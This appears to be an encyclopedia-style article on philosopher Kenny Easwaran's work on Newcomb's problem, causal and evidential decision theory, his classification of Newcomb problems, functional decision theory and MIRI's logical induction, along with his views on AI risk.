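# Kenny Easwaran on decision theory and its bearing on AI agents

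## Newcomb's problem and Easwaran's route to it

Kenny Easwaran is a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, who works on probability and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. His connection with AI safety is mostly through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing after someone has predicted the choice. He worked on it partly at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Most of his papers deal with infinite quantities in probability, what belief is, and how mathematicians come to accept a proof, rather than with AI. Still, decision theory applies to anything that pursues goals, and *New faculty interview* (2023), from the UCI School of Social Sciences, mentions humans, artificial intelligence and animals together in describing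 his research.

Easwaran earned degrees at Stanford in mathematics and in philosophy and music (2002), then a doctorate at Berkeley in logic and the methodology of science (2008), with a dissertation on conditional probability advised by Branden Fitelson. Easwaran's curriculum vitae (2023) then lists a research fellowship at the Australian National University, positions at the University of Southern California from 2009 and Texas A&M from 2014, and an associate professorship in Irvine's Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science from 2023. The dispute over Newcomb's problem also starts with conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given another.

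### Acts, states and outcomes

Much of decision theory builds on a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). An *act* is what the agent chooses. A *state* is a way the rest of the world may be. Together they fix an *outcome*. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has two acts (carry it, leave it), two states (rain, no rain) and so four outcomes. The agent has a *credence* in each state, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and puts a *utility* on each outcome, a number for how much the agent values it. The *expected utility* of an act multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

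EU(A) = P(S₁) × U(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × U(A, S₂) + …

A rational agent, on this account, picks an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other.

The probabilities in that formula don't depend on the act, though the utilities do. Savage's agent uses the same credence in rain for both acts, which is fine because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The formula can give bad advice when the states depend on the act. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam and takes "pass" and "fail" as the states. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she hasn't, because studying is no fun. Failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she hasn't. Not studying *dominates* studying, meaning that it gives the better outcome in both states, so it has the higher expected utility in Savage's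 formula whatever her credence in passing. This is bad advice, because studying raises her chance of passing.

One fix is to let the probabilities vary with the act. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took this approach, and Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents it as an improvement on Savage's for this reason.

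One can also keep Savage's formula and choose better states. Suppose studying never makes anyone fail. Then the student can divide the possibilities into "I pass either way" (20%), "I pass only if I study" (70%) and "I fail either way" (10%). Her decision doesn't affect which of these is true, so she can use the same credences for both acts. The sums are the same as before, 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. As long as the act is relevant to the state only by causing it, the choice between the two repairs is mostly a matter of convenience.

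### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the repairs lead to different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

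| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The choice is evidence of what the predictor did earlier but can't change it. Philosophers call any decision a "Newcomb problem" if the act correlates with the state but does not cause it.

In *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an act's value is the utility to expect given that the agent performs it. Suppose the predictor is right only 60% of the time and utility equals dollars. Given one-boxing, the chance of the million is 60%, so the expected value is 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000. Given two-boxing, the chance of the million is 40%, so the expected value is 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000. Under EDT, the agent should therefore take one box.

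Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the value of an act depends on what it would cause. Let *p* be the agent's credence that the million is already there. The agent's choice can't change whether it is there, so the same *p* goes into both calculations. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

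The puzzle doesn't need a perfect predictor, though people often dismiss it because none exists. If the predictor is right with probability *c*, EDT favours one box when *c* × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − *c*) × $1,001,000 + *c* × $1,000, or *c* > 0.5005. Yost and Mebius derive the same figure, 50.05%, in *The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a 2026 video for the science channel Veritasium that thanks Easwaran among its expert advisers. An observant friend could probably predict that well. The threshold is this low only because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

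The calculation assumes that the predictor is equally good at identifying one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose instead that it guesses "two boxes" for everyone, in a population where 60% take two boxes. It is right 60% of the time, but its guesses carry no information. The opaque box is always empty, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. With Newcomb's amounts, EDT recommends one-boxing if the chance of the million is more than a tenth of a percentage point higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

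Defenders of both theories can claim to respect Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts, but as Schwarz points out, they mean different things by "independent". CDT requires causal independence, which the contents of the box satisfy. EDT requires probabilistic independence, meaning that learning the act doesn't change the credence in the state. The contents of the box fail that test, but "the predictor guessed right" and "the predictor guessed wrong" pass it, because their probabilities are 60% and 40% whichever act the agent chooses. Applying Savage's formula to those states again gives $600,000 against $401,000. A causal decision theorist will object that the agent does influence whether the guess was right, since the box is already filled or empty and the choice settles it. So the independence requirement can't settle which theory is right until we know which kind of independence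 matters.

The case for one-boxing rests largely on the fact that people who take one box mostly leave rich, while people who take two mostly don't. Defenders of CDT answer that the one-boxers had better options in front of them. Schwarz compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than people in economy, but not because of where they sit. He also asks the reader to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. Since the agent already knows what the advice will be, it is hard to see why they should need to hear it before acting on it.

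Stranger still, EDT can recommend paying to stay ignorant. In Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is 95% reliable threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box before the choice unless the agent pays £100,000. An EDT agent who saw the contents would take both boxes, whatever was inside. The agent knows this, so it treats not paying as evidence that the opaque box is empty, and EDT recommends paying.

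People still disagree about the answer, even after reflection. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. About two-thirds of the more than 24,000 Veritasium viewers who answered a poll chose one box, though a poll of a channel's own audience is weak evidence about people in general.

### Causal graphs and interventions

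CDT needs to separate what an act causes from what it merely indicates. A common tool for this is the *causal graph*, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to their direct effects. For example, when the link between smoking and cancer became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene might cause both a desire to smoke and cancer. Their graph has arrows from the gene to smoking and to cancer, but none from smoking to cancer. The rival graph has an arrow from smoking to cancer. Both graphs predict more cancer among smokers, so counting cases among people who chose for themselves whether to smoke can't show which graph is right.

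An experiment would show whether smoking causes cancer or, as the companies claim, a gene causes both. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each subject, makes the "heads" smoke and stops the "tails" from smoking. The coin now determines who smokes, and the gene no longer affects it. This is an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside and so removes the causal arrows pointing into that variable but keeps those pointing out of it. If smoking causes cancer, the smoking group will still have more of it. If the companies are right, the difference will disappear, because carriers of the gene will end up in both groups in about equal proportion.

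Anyone who believes the companies' story faces a Newcomb problem in deciding whether to smoke. In Schwarz's version, smoking is worth one unit of utility and avoiding cancer is worth ten. The agent's credence in getting cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given not smoking. Under EDT, smoking then has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so the agent should give up something enjoyable that the agent believes is harmless. Under an intervention, the chance of cancer is the same either way, so smoking is better by one unit. Many philosophers consider EDT's recommendation a serious objection to the theory. Its defenders reply, in what is sometimes called the tickle defence, that an agent who notices a craving for cigarettes already has the bad news about the gene, and that smoking provides no further evidence of it.

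Newcomb's original problem has a graph of the same general shape. The agent's character before the prediction has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction, which in turn has an arrow to the contents of the box. An intervention on the act removes the arrow from character to act. Schwarz's blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* explains the effect: given that the agent one-boxes, the million is probably there, but given an *intervention* to one-box, the probability of the million is the same as it was beforehand. On this reading, a CDT agent treats its own choice as an intervention. Schwarz objects that nothing guarantees that interventions of the right kind are available. When an agent thinks the matter over and then reaches for a box, no coin toss has overridden its choice, and the thinking is presumably part of what the predictor studied. CDT can do without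 interventions, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a version by the philosopher David Lewis in which the states themselves specify what depends causally on what, much like the student's "I pass only if I study".

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), writing at MIRI, defend *functional decision theory* (FDT), on which an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure, rather than which physical act, would have the best results, wherever that procedure is run or predicted. A good predictor works from a model of the agent, and they compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that give the same answer to the same sum. If an FDT agent were to take two boxes, the predictor's model would also have arrived at two boxes, and the opaque box would probably be empty. The agent therefore takes one box, as EDT recommends.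 In the smoking case, the gene for cancer contains no model of anybody's reasoning, so the agent smokes, as CDT recommends.

### From pseudo-problem to research topic

At the end of an August 2015 episode of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, Easwaran told the host, Julia Galef, that he had long regarded Newcomb problems as pseudo-problems to be ignored. This view makes some sense for someone who starts from Savage. If a decision table is well formed only when its states are independent of its acts, a puzzle that relies on dependence between them looks like a badly drawn table.

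His record of talks fits that account. Easwaran lists talks on dominance in decision theory as early as 2006, but none with Newcomb's name in the title until May 2015. He had turned to the problem earlier, at a MIRI workshop in September 2013, where he developed the idea of sorting Newcomb problems by their causal structure. This made a family of cases with different causal graphs out of what had looked like one artificial puzzle, and it treated the decision theories as different views about where in the graph to intervene. He presented a first version of the paper at a Cambridge conference on self-prediction in AI and decision theory, and *Synthese* published the finished paper in 2019.

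Answering questions on Reddit in *I'm Kenny Easwaran, philosopher working on formal epistemology, decision theory*, Easwaran (2017) still wanted something like Savage's theory as the base, with every Newcomb-type problem translated into a form where acts and states are independent, "rather than CDT or EDT". He didn't explain how to do the translation, and the two ways of describing the predictor show that the choice of translation matters a lot. Asked whether he would take one box or two, he replied, "I have a really hard time with this, but probably one." He added that he would like to be the kind of person who one-boxes, and also to grab the second box by accident.

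## How Easwaran classifies Newcomb problems and decision theories

In the *Synthese* paper, Easwaran classifies Newcomb problems by their payoff tables and by the causal structure that correlates the act with the state. He classifies decision theories by the point or points in that structure where an intervention bears on whether the agent is rational. In Newcomb's problem, an agent gets the most money by having a one-boxing character but taking the second box by accident. Because of the agent's character, the opaque box contains the million, and the slip adds $1,000.

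### Payoffs and causes

Payoffs alone can't explain why people react so differently to the famous cases. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Yost and Mebius's version, each gets three coins if both cooperate and one if both defect, while a lone defector gets five and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns more coins whatever the other player does. But if the other player is a twin who thinks almost exactly as the agent does, cooperating is good evidence that the twin will cooperate too. The four outcomes have the same order of preference in Newcomb's problem and in the smoking case, which philosophers call the *smoking lesion*. Two-boxing and smoking correspond to defecting.

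Other payoff tables cause a different kind of trouble. In "Death in Damascus", which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man knows that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. Which city is better for him depends on where Death is waiting. The more confident he becomes that he will go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks under CDT, and vice versa. The causal structure can be the same as in Newcomb's problem, with a prediction based on the man's character.

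Plenty of people would take one box and still smoke, though. Since the payoffs have the same shape, the difference has to lie in why act and state are correlated. Usually they share a cause somewhere in the agent's own history, which one can draw roughly as a chain:

genes → character → psychological state → decision → act

In the smoking lesion, the correlated state branches off at the start, because the gene also causes the cancer. In Newcomb's problem, it branches off at the agent's character, or at their psychological state when the predictor made its guess. In Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* (1983), it branches off later still, at the decision itself. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and the person can keep it without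 drinking the toxin.

The *desert hitchhiker*, a case from Derek Parfit, is similar. A driver who reads faces well will take a stranded traveller to town only if the traveller sincerely intends to pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying.

An intervention changes nothing upstream of it, so it affects the correlated state only if that state branches off at the link where the intervention occurs or at a later one.

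| Problem | Where the state branches off | Intervening on character favours | Intervening on the decision favours | Intervening on the act favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Genes | Smoking | Smoking | Smoking |
| Newcomb's problem | Character | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Toxin puzzle | Decision | Intending to drink | Intending to drink | Not drinking |
| Desert hitchhiker | Decision | Intending to pay | Intending to pay | Not paying |
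| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Whatever made the twins alike | Defecting | Defecting | Defecting |

Defection wins in the last row because changing one twin's character does not affect the other twin, though people often use the twin case to argue for cooperating. Cooperation wins only if the intervention is on something the twins share. Easwaran describes a theory of this sort in a footnote, which assumes that both players run the same algorithm. Both do well if the algorithm outputs cooperation and badly if it outputs defection, so on this theory it ought to output cooperation.

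Judging an agent by its character also differs from following EDT, although both favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In the toxin case, the agent decides whether to drink after the money has either arrived or not, and in the hitchhiker case, the agent decides whether to pay after reaching town. An EDT agent can learn nothing more from its own act by then, so it neither drinks nor pays. A CDT agent would do the same.

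"Character" is a loose word for what the predictor studies, and a later classification is more precise. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) adds variables for the mechanisms behind the ordinary variables, which gives the agent's decision rule its own place in the graph. The graph then no longer needs a separate "predisposition" to explain why choice and prediction match. The paper also distinguishes predicting a decision from predicting a decision rule. This matters in "transparent" versions of the problem, where the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The agent sees either a full box or an empty one, but its decision rule covers what it would do in either case.

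### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion in numbers

Here are some made-up figures for Newcomb's problem. Half of all people have a one-boxer's character and half have a two-boxer's, and everyone acts in character 90% of the time. The predictor reads character perfectly but can't foresee when someone will act out of character. The agent doesn't know which character they have, so their credence that the million is in the box is 50%.

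An intervention on the act does not change the 50% chance that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000. An intervention on character does change the prediction. A one-boxer's character is worth $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $1,000,100, because the million is always there and one time in ten the agent takes both boxes and gets the extra $1,000. A two-boxer's character is worth 0.9 × $1,000 = $900. Two-boxing is therefore the best act even though the one-boxer's character is the best one to have.

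In the smoking lesion, the utilities are again +1 for smoking and −10 for cancer. Suppose that half of all people carry the gene, that all carriers and nobody else get cancer, and that 80% of carriers and 20% of other people smoke. An intervention on the act leaves the chance of cancer at 50%, so smoking is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and abstaining is worth −5. For an intervention on character, suppose that someone with a smoker's character smokes 90% of the time and someone with an abstainer's character 10% of the time. The chance of cancer is still 50%, because the gene comes before character in the chain. A smoker's character is therefore worth 0.9 − 5 = −4.1 and an abstainer's is worth 0.1 − 5 = −4.9. Smoking does better under both interventions, whereas simple EDT recommends abstaining.

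The tickle defence avoids this result. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) traces a version of it to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued that a common cause can affect an agent's actions only through the agent's beliefs and desires. On the figures above, an agent who has noticed that they have a smoker's character is 87.5% likely to carry the gene. Their choice doesn't change that probability, so smoking is worth −7.75 and abstaining −8.75, and Eells's agent smokes. By the same reasoning, an agent who knows their own character in Newcomb's problem learns nothing about the opaque box from their choice, and takes both boxes. Evidentialists who use this defence therefore give up the one-box answer to Newcomb's problem, the case that drew many people to EDT.

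### The tragedy of rationality

In his 2017 answers on Reddit, Easwaran said that the best character and the best act are both rational, even when the best character doesn't produce the best act. He treats rationality as a virtue that a system can have, consisting at least partly in being effective at achieving its aims. People have many such systems, ranging from personality, which shapes a whole way of life, through habits and intentions, which guide behaviour over shorter periods, to plans for particular events and individual acts. In a Newcomb problem, the most effective habits lead to acts that aren't the most effective ones available in the moment, so a person can't be rational in both habits and acts. Easwaran calls this a "tragedy of rationality", a phrase also used in the title of his podcast episode, *Kenny Easwaran on "Newcomb's Paradox and the tragedy of rationality"* (2015).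 He told the Reddit readers that he didn't yet have a fully worked out argument for this view.

In Newcomb's problem the loss is only $1,000, which is small compared with the $1 million gained, but in other cases it can be much larger. In Yost and Mebius's example of nuclear deterrence, a president who is sure to retaliate may prevent an attack, but if the missiles come anyway, retaliating could kill nearly everyone on the planet. Many people would want the president to have that disposition but not to act on it.

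Easwaran's definition also suggests how far back along the chain to go. It would be better not to carry the gene for cancer, but nobody would call the carriers irrational. Habits and plans help people get what they value, and can do so well or badly, whereas a gene that causes a craving and a tumour doesn't serve the person's goals at all.

Easwaran compares the tragedy to the dispute between act and rule utilitarianism. An act utilitarian judges each act by its consequences. A rule utilitarian judges rules by the consequences of following them, and judges acts by whether they fit the best rules. Suppose a lie would do a little good today, but a firm habit of honesty does more good over a lifetime. The act utilitarian favours the lie and the rule utilitarian condemns it. Under a third view, global consequentialism, acts, rules and motives are each judged directly by their own consequences,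 even when the best motive produces a wrong act. Easwaran's bibliography includes several works on this view, and its nearest counterpart seems to be what he calls "pluralist decision theory", which holds both that the habit of one-boxing is right and that the act of one-boxing is wrong.

### Objections

Two verdicts are not much help to someone standing in front of the boxes and wondering what to do. A pluralist can answer that the advice depends on what the person is deciding. Parents raising a child in a world full of predictors should raise a one-boxer, while a person already in the room should take both boxes. Easwaran says something similar about people unsure which moral theory is correct. In one sense they should do whatever the correct theory recommends, but that is useless to somebody who doesn't know which theory it is, so there must be another level of "should".

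Causal decision theorists will be happy with that answer, since it tells the person in the room to take two boxes. They can agree that a one-boxing character is good to have, but add that nobody can choose their character on the way into the room. On their view, only the act can be rational or irrational, because only the act is up for choice. A pluralist might want a better reason to evaluate only the act, since people also make plans, train themselves and form habits, and they do these things for reasons.

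Like a plan, the act has causes in the agent's psychology, so it doesn't start the causal chain either. That seems enough to show that plans and habits can be rational or irrational, but not that a person already in the room has any reason to care which habits would have been best.

One-boxers think the person does have a reason, because they hold that the rational act is the one a rational character produces. A speaker in Yost and Mebius's video imagines a robot that can rewire itself to keep every commitment it would have been good to make, including commitments about problems it hadn't heard of yet. Such a robot takes one box without any sense of conflict. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also wants to tie rationality more closely to doing well, but doesn't think the wealth of EDT agents in Newcomb's problem vindicates EDT, because their success doesn't carry over to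 other problems.

Probably the best reply is Parfit's, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that whatever he does under its influence is rational too. Drinking Kavka's toxin after the money has arrived looks much the same, since it may come from an excellent character but makes the person ill for no benefit. A one-boxer can answer that the drugged man isn't acting for reasons at all, whereas someone who keeps a good commitment is. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept.

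### Intervening on oneself

The conflict between character and act is easiest to see when people sometimes act out of character. If the predictor is perfect, no one with a one-boxing character ever takes both boxes, so the $1,001,000 outcome never happens, and it is unclear what it means to hold the character fixed and change the act. The problem is worse for a deterministic algorithm because, as Easwaran points out, logic determines its output. Comparing what would happen if it cooperated with what would happen if it defected therefore requires supposing at least one logical impossibility.

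Ordinary determinism also causes problems for causal decision theory. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) asks whether someone who cares only about speaking the truth, and who is confident of some deterministic theory, must say "yes" when asked if it is true. He also asks whether an agent must take two boxes when doing so causally dominates taking one. Causal decision theorists would like to answer yes to both questions, but the answers are hard to combine. If the past and the laws of nature fix what the agent does, then supposing that the agent does something else means supposing a different past or a broken law. If the past were different, the opaque box might have had different contents, and if a law were broken, the deterministic theory would be false.

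If the brain isn't fully deterministic, a random electromagnetic fluctuation might sometimes make a hand reach for one box. Schwarz objects that this would be no use to a decision theorist, even though it counts as an intervention in the technical sense. The agent doesn't control the fluctuation, which needn't depend on what the agent believes or wants, so its effects are a poor guide to whether one-boxing is a good choice. The same worry applies to interventions on character, since a person who decides to become a one-boxer does so because of the character they already have.

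Evidence about one's own upcoming choice raises a further difficulty. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern uses causal models to construct new Newcomb problems in which the agent has such evidence. Suppose a reliable friend tells the agent, "You're going to take both boxes." To evaluate one-boxing, the agent has to imagine an intervention that makes the friend wrong, while still using whatever the remark reveals about the agent's character and so about the opaque box. The agent can't simply add the remark to their evidence, because it contradicts the act they are considering. Stern proposes a new way for interventionists to update on such evidence.

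Easwaran accepts that difficulties in causal modelling create problems for decision theories in the settings where Newcomb problems arise. These problems affect his classification as well as CDT, because he distinguishes the theories by their points of intervention. The classification can still show how two theories differ, even if nobody can intervene at the point one of them specifies.

### Easwaran's own choice

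When asked about the boxes, Easwaran answered "probably one", which is a little odd for a pluralist. By his own account, one-boxing is an irrational act, even though a person of rational character would do it. His answer makes more sense as a guess about what he would do, or as a sign that he gives character more weight than acts, but he didn't say which he meant.

His other remark from 2017, that Newcomb problems should be recast so that acts and states are independent, fits the classification better than it first seems to. He named two possible bases for this: Savage's theory and Lara Buchak's, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. One way to recast the problems, which Easwaran didn't spell out, is to pick a point on the chain and use as states only things that an intervention there can't change. If the agent is choosing an act, the contents of the opaque box can be a state,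 and two-boxing dominates. If the agent is choosing a character, the contents depend on the choice, so they are part of the outcome. The states are then things like how well the predictor reads character, and if it does so well enough, the one-boxer's character does better. Acts and states are causally independent in both decision tables, so Savage's formula works in each, but it doesn't determine which table to use.

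## Functional decision theory, MIRI and Easwaran's remarks on AI

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) favor the table in which the agent chooses how to decide, so that the prediction depends on the choice. By 2017 Easwaran had been talking for several years to people who held this view or a similar one.

### Meetings in Berkeley and Cambridge

Easwaran's earliest documented contact with MIRI is the September 2013 workshop where he had the idea for his classification. In 2017 he wrote on Reddit that MIRI had invited him "a few times" and that he had enjoyed the conference it put on with some philosophers at Cambridge. He gave a talk called "Towards a Classification of Newcomb Problems" at that conference, which was held in May 2015 and was about self-prediction. His CV, which runs to December 2023, lists no job at MIRI and no grant from it. It does list a place on the programme committee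 of a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, and a 2022 student research course on "self-evaluating AI".

Predicting one's own choice is awkward because the prediction can change the choice. Easwaran made a similar point on Reddit about stock markets. Finding a better way to predict a market changes how it moves, because the people who move the market are also trying to predict it, whereas a better way to predict a comet rarely changes its course. The man in Death in Damascus faces a similar problem, because whenever he concludes that he is going to Aleppo, he has a reason to go to Damascus.

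MIRI had a practical reason to care about decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests requires work on decision theory. It claims that the standard theories can't describe an ideal decision procedure that an artificial system could approximate.

### The latest moment and the earliest

A Reddit reader asked Easwaran whether FDT solves the tragedy of rationality. He hadn't yet read the paper the reader had in mind, by Levinstein and Soares, though he expected to see them present it a few weeks later, so he was responding to the general idea, which he knew from conversation.

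Easwaran said that causal decision theorists place rationality at "the latest possible moment", when the hand does or doesn't take the second box. Functional decision theorists place it at the earliest, which he described as a "fictional self-creation moment of choosing what algorithm to be". He thought it was valid to evaluate both, as well as points in between, such as the moment of planning or a period of education.

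If that is right, FDT avoids the tragedy rather than solving it, because it evaluates only one point in the chain. CDT does much the same at the other end. In Newcomb's problem, an agent running the best algorithm still forgoes $1,000 it could have taken.

A defender of FDT can reply that nothing is left to evaluate at the later moment. If the agent is an algorithm, the act is what the algorithm outputs, and it makes no sense to want the algorithm to output "one box" while the agent takes two. This reply is good for a program but weaker for people, who slip, get tired and change their minds, so their acts can differ from their habits.

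The word "fictional" is also a little unfair. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the agent decides now, using the same procedure that has already run in the predictor's model, so it doesn't have to pretend to be present at its own creation. Causal decision theorists dispute that this amounts to *choosing* what the model did.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual mugging* is a harder test than Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer at least gets the million. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. On tails, it asks for the $100. The predictor explains all this after the coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

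Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of zero. After the toss, paying only loses $100. The predictor need not be very accurate. If it is right with probability *c* for both kinds of agent, being a payer is better when 500,000 × (2*c* − 1) > 50, or *c* > 0.50005.

When the case came up on *Rationally Speaking* in 2015, with these amounts, Easwaran said that he wouldn't pay. CDT and EDT also recommend not paying, CDT because paying can't cause anything good, and EDT because the agent already knows how the coin landed, so paying isn't evidence of getting a million.

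His refusal to pay the mugger is a bit hard to reconcile with his answer of "probably one" in Newcomb's problem, since evaluating from the earliest moment favours giving up money in both cases. The difference may be that the one-boxer can still hope the million is there, while the person facing the mugger knows it isn't. As a pluralist, he could also say that the policy of paying and the act of refusing are both rational, and that his answer was about the act. But he gave these answers offhand, two years apart, so they probably aren't strong evidence of a worked-out theory.

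According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between people at MIRI and at the funder Open Philanthropy, MIRI's researchers replaced Yudkowsky's 2010 *timeless decision theory* with FDT and a closely related theory because the older theory fails on cases like this one. An agent will refuse if it takes into account that the coin landed tails before asking which output would be best.

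The remedy is *policy selection*, one of two ideas that Soares and Fallenstein consider promising. The agent picks a *policy*, a rule that gives an act for everything it might observe, rather than an act for the situation it finds itself in. It compares policies by how well they do across all possible observations. "Pay on tails" then beats "refuse on tails" by $499,950, so the agent pays even though it can see the coin.

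Someone who refuses to pay can accept all of this arithmetic. They would have signed a contract to pay before the toss, and so would a causal decision theorist, because signing would have caused the predictor to expect payment, but nobody offered them one. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should keep a bargain it never made because it would have been a good one to make. The self-wiring robot in Yost and Mebius's video keeps such bargains. I suspect most people would keep the $100.

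Another argument for paying applies if the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent being asked for $100. An agent who hears the request then can't be sure it is the real one. If it is the simulation, paying causes the real agent to receive a million dollars. An agent that cares about the real agent's money could therefore pay for purely causal reasons, so this isn't really an argument for FDT.

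Policy selection also raises an odd question about how early the agent should choose its policy. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin toss, with "even" for heads and "odd" for tails. The agent calculates that the digit is odd. Should it still pay, because before the calculation it would have given "even" a 50% chance? Unlike the result of a fair coin toss, the digit could not have been different, so an FDT agent that pays must take seriously what would follow from an arithmetical falsehood.

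### Supposing that a program does otherwise

FDT faces the same difficulty in ordinary cases, because supposing that a deterministic algorithm gives a different output means supposing something logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein's other promising idea, *logical counterfactuals*, is meant to make sense of such suppositions.

People rarely notice the problem, since nobody knows their own algorithm. A program that can read its own code is more exposed to it. Suppose the program can take $5 or $10, looks for true statements of the form "if I take this, I get that", and will take the $5. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. A program that relied on this statement would take the $5, which would make the statement true, so logic alone would not reveal the mistake.

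Causal graphs don't obviously help, because no experiment can cut the link between an algorithm and its output in the way that an experimenter can stop a gene from affecting who smokes. It is also unclear what else should change along with the output. If 6 × 7 were 43, would 7 × 6 also be 43, and would 12 × 7 be 86? FDT needs answers to questions like these because two programs are seldom exact copies. Whether an agent should cooperate with a program that differs from it by a few lines depends on what that program would do if the agent's own output were different.

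### Logical induction and proofs that others can use

Easwaran had more praise for MIRI's work on a related problem. Standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth, which no real reasoner is. He gave the example of whether 1947563473 is prime. He said that in an idealised sense of "should", an agent should already be certain of the answer, but that in another sense, someone who considers both possibilities is under no internal pressure to be certain of the true one.

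MIRI's 2016 paper on *logical induction* describes an algorithm with sensible credences of the second kind. It treats credences as prices in a market. A claim such as "this number is prime" pays $1 if it turns out to be true, and its price is the algorithm's credence in it. The algorithm sets prices over time so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the digits of π followed a pattern that a quick calculation could detect, a trader could exploit prices that ignored it, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern. If there is no such pattern, the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle near 10 cents.

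Easwaran called this a "useful breakthrough", but added that it didn't yet address the problem that motivated MIRI's work on decision theory. He didn't say which problem he meant, but it was probably logical counterfactuals. Suppose an agent has a credence of 10% that a program cooperates. Once the agent has worked out that the program won't cooperate, it can't use that credence to determine what else would be true if the program did.

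Easwaran was already interested in uncertainty about mathematics in 2009, when he published "Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability". The paper has a section on applying probability to mathematical claims, and on Reddit he pointed to logical induction as an interesting newer approach. But the paper's main idea is that mathematicians aim to give reasons that other people can accept as their own, rather than to reach high confidence.

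A randomised test for primes shows the difference. Each round checks the candidate using a number picked at random. A candidate that isn't prime passes a round with a probability of at most one in four, so its chance of passing twenty independent rounds is less than one in a trillion. Many long published proofs are probably more likely than that to contain a mistake. But a colleague who reads the record of the test sees only twenty numbers and twenty passes, and has to trust that the numbers were chosen at random, because a cheat could have searched for twenty that a non-prime candidate would pass. An ordinary proof doesn't require this trust, because readers can check the steps themselves.

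Mathematicians also take plenty on trust, which might seem to count against Easwaran's point. They cite results they haven't checked, and they leave out steps. Easwaran accepts that nobody writes out every step. He said in 2017 that no one wants fully formalised arguments except people working on computer-aided proof. His point still holds if readers could fill the gaps from what is on the page. He also thinks that mathematicians mostly find their results by induction, and that deduction is most useful when they write them up for others.

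### AI risk, markets and cities

Easwaran has said less about AI risk itself. In the 2017 session, a reader asked what he thought of MIRI, the rationality community around the forum LessWrong, and AI risk research. He said he found the people "really interesting to talk to", and that their views on Newcomb-style problems were among the most interesting new ways he had seen in quite a while to justify some intuitions. But he was "not as convinced as they are" that the issues they discuss in AI risk are important. He mentioned a long Facebook discussion about how AI risk compares with the risk in other complex intelligent systems, such as the risk some people attribute to neoliberal market capitalism.

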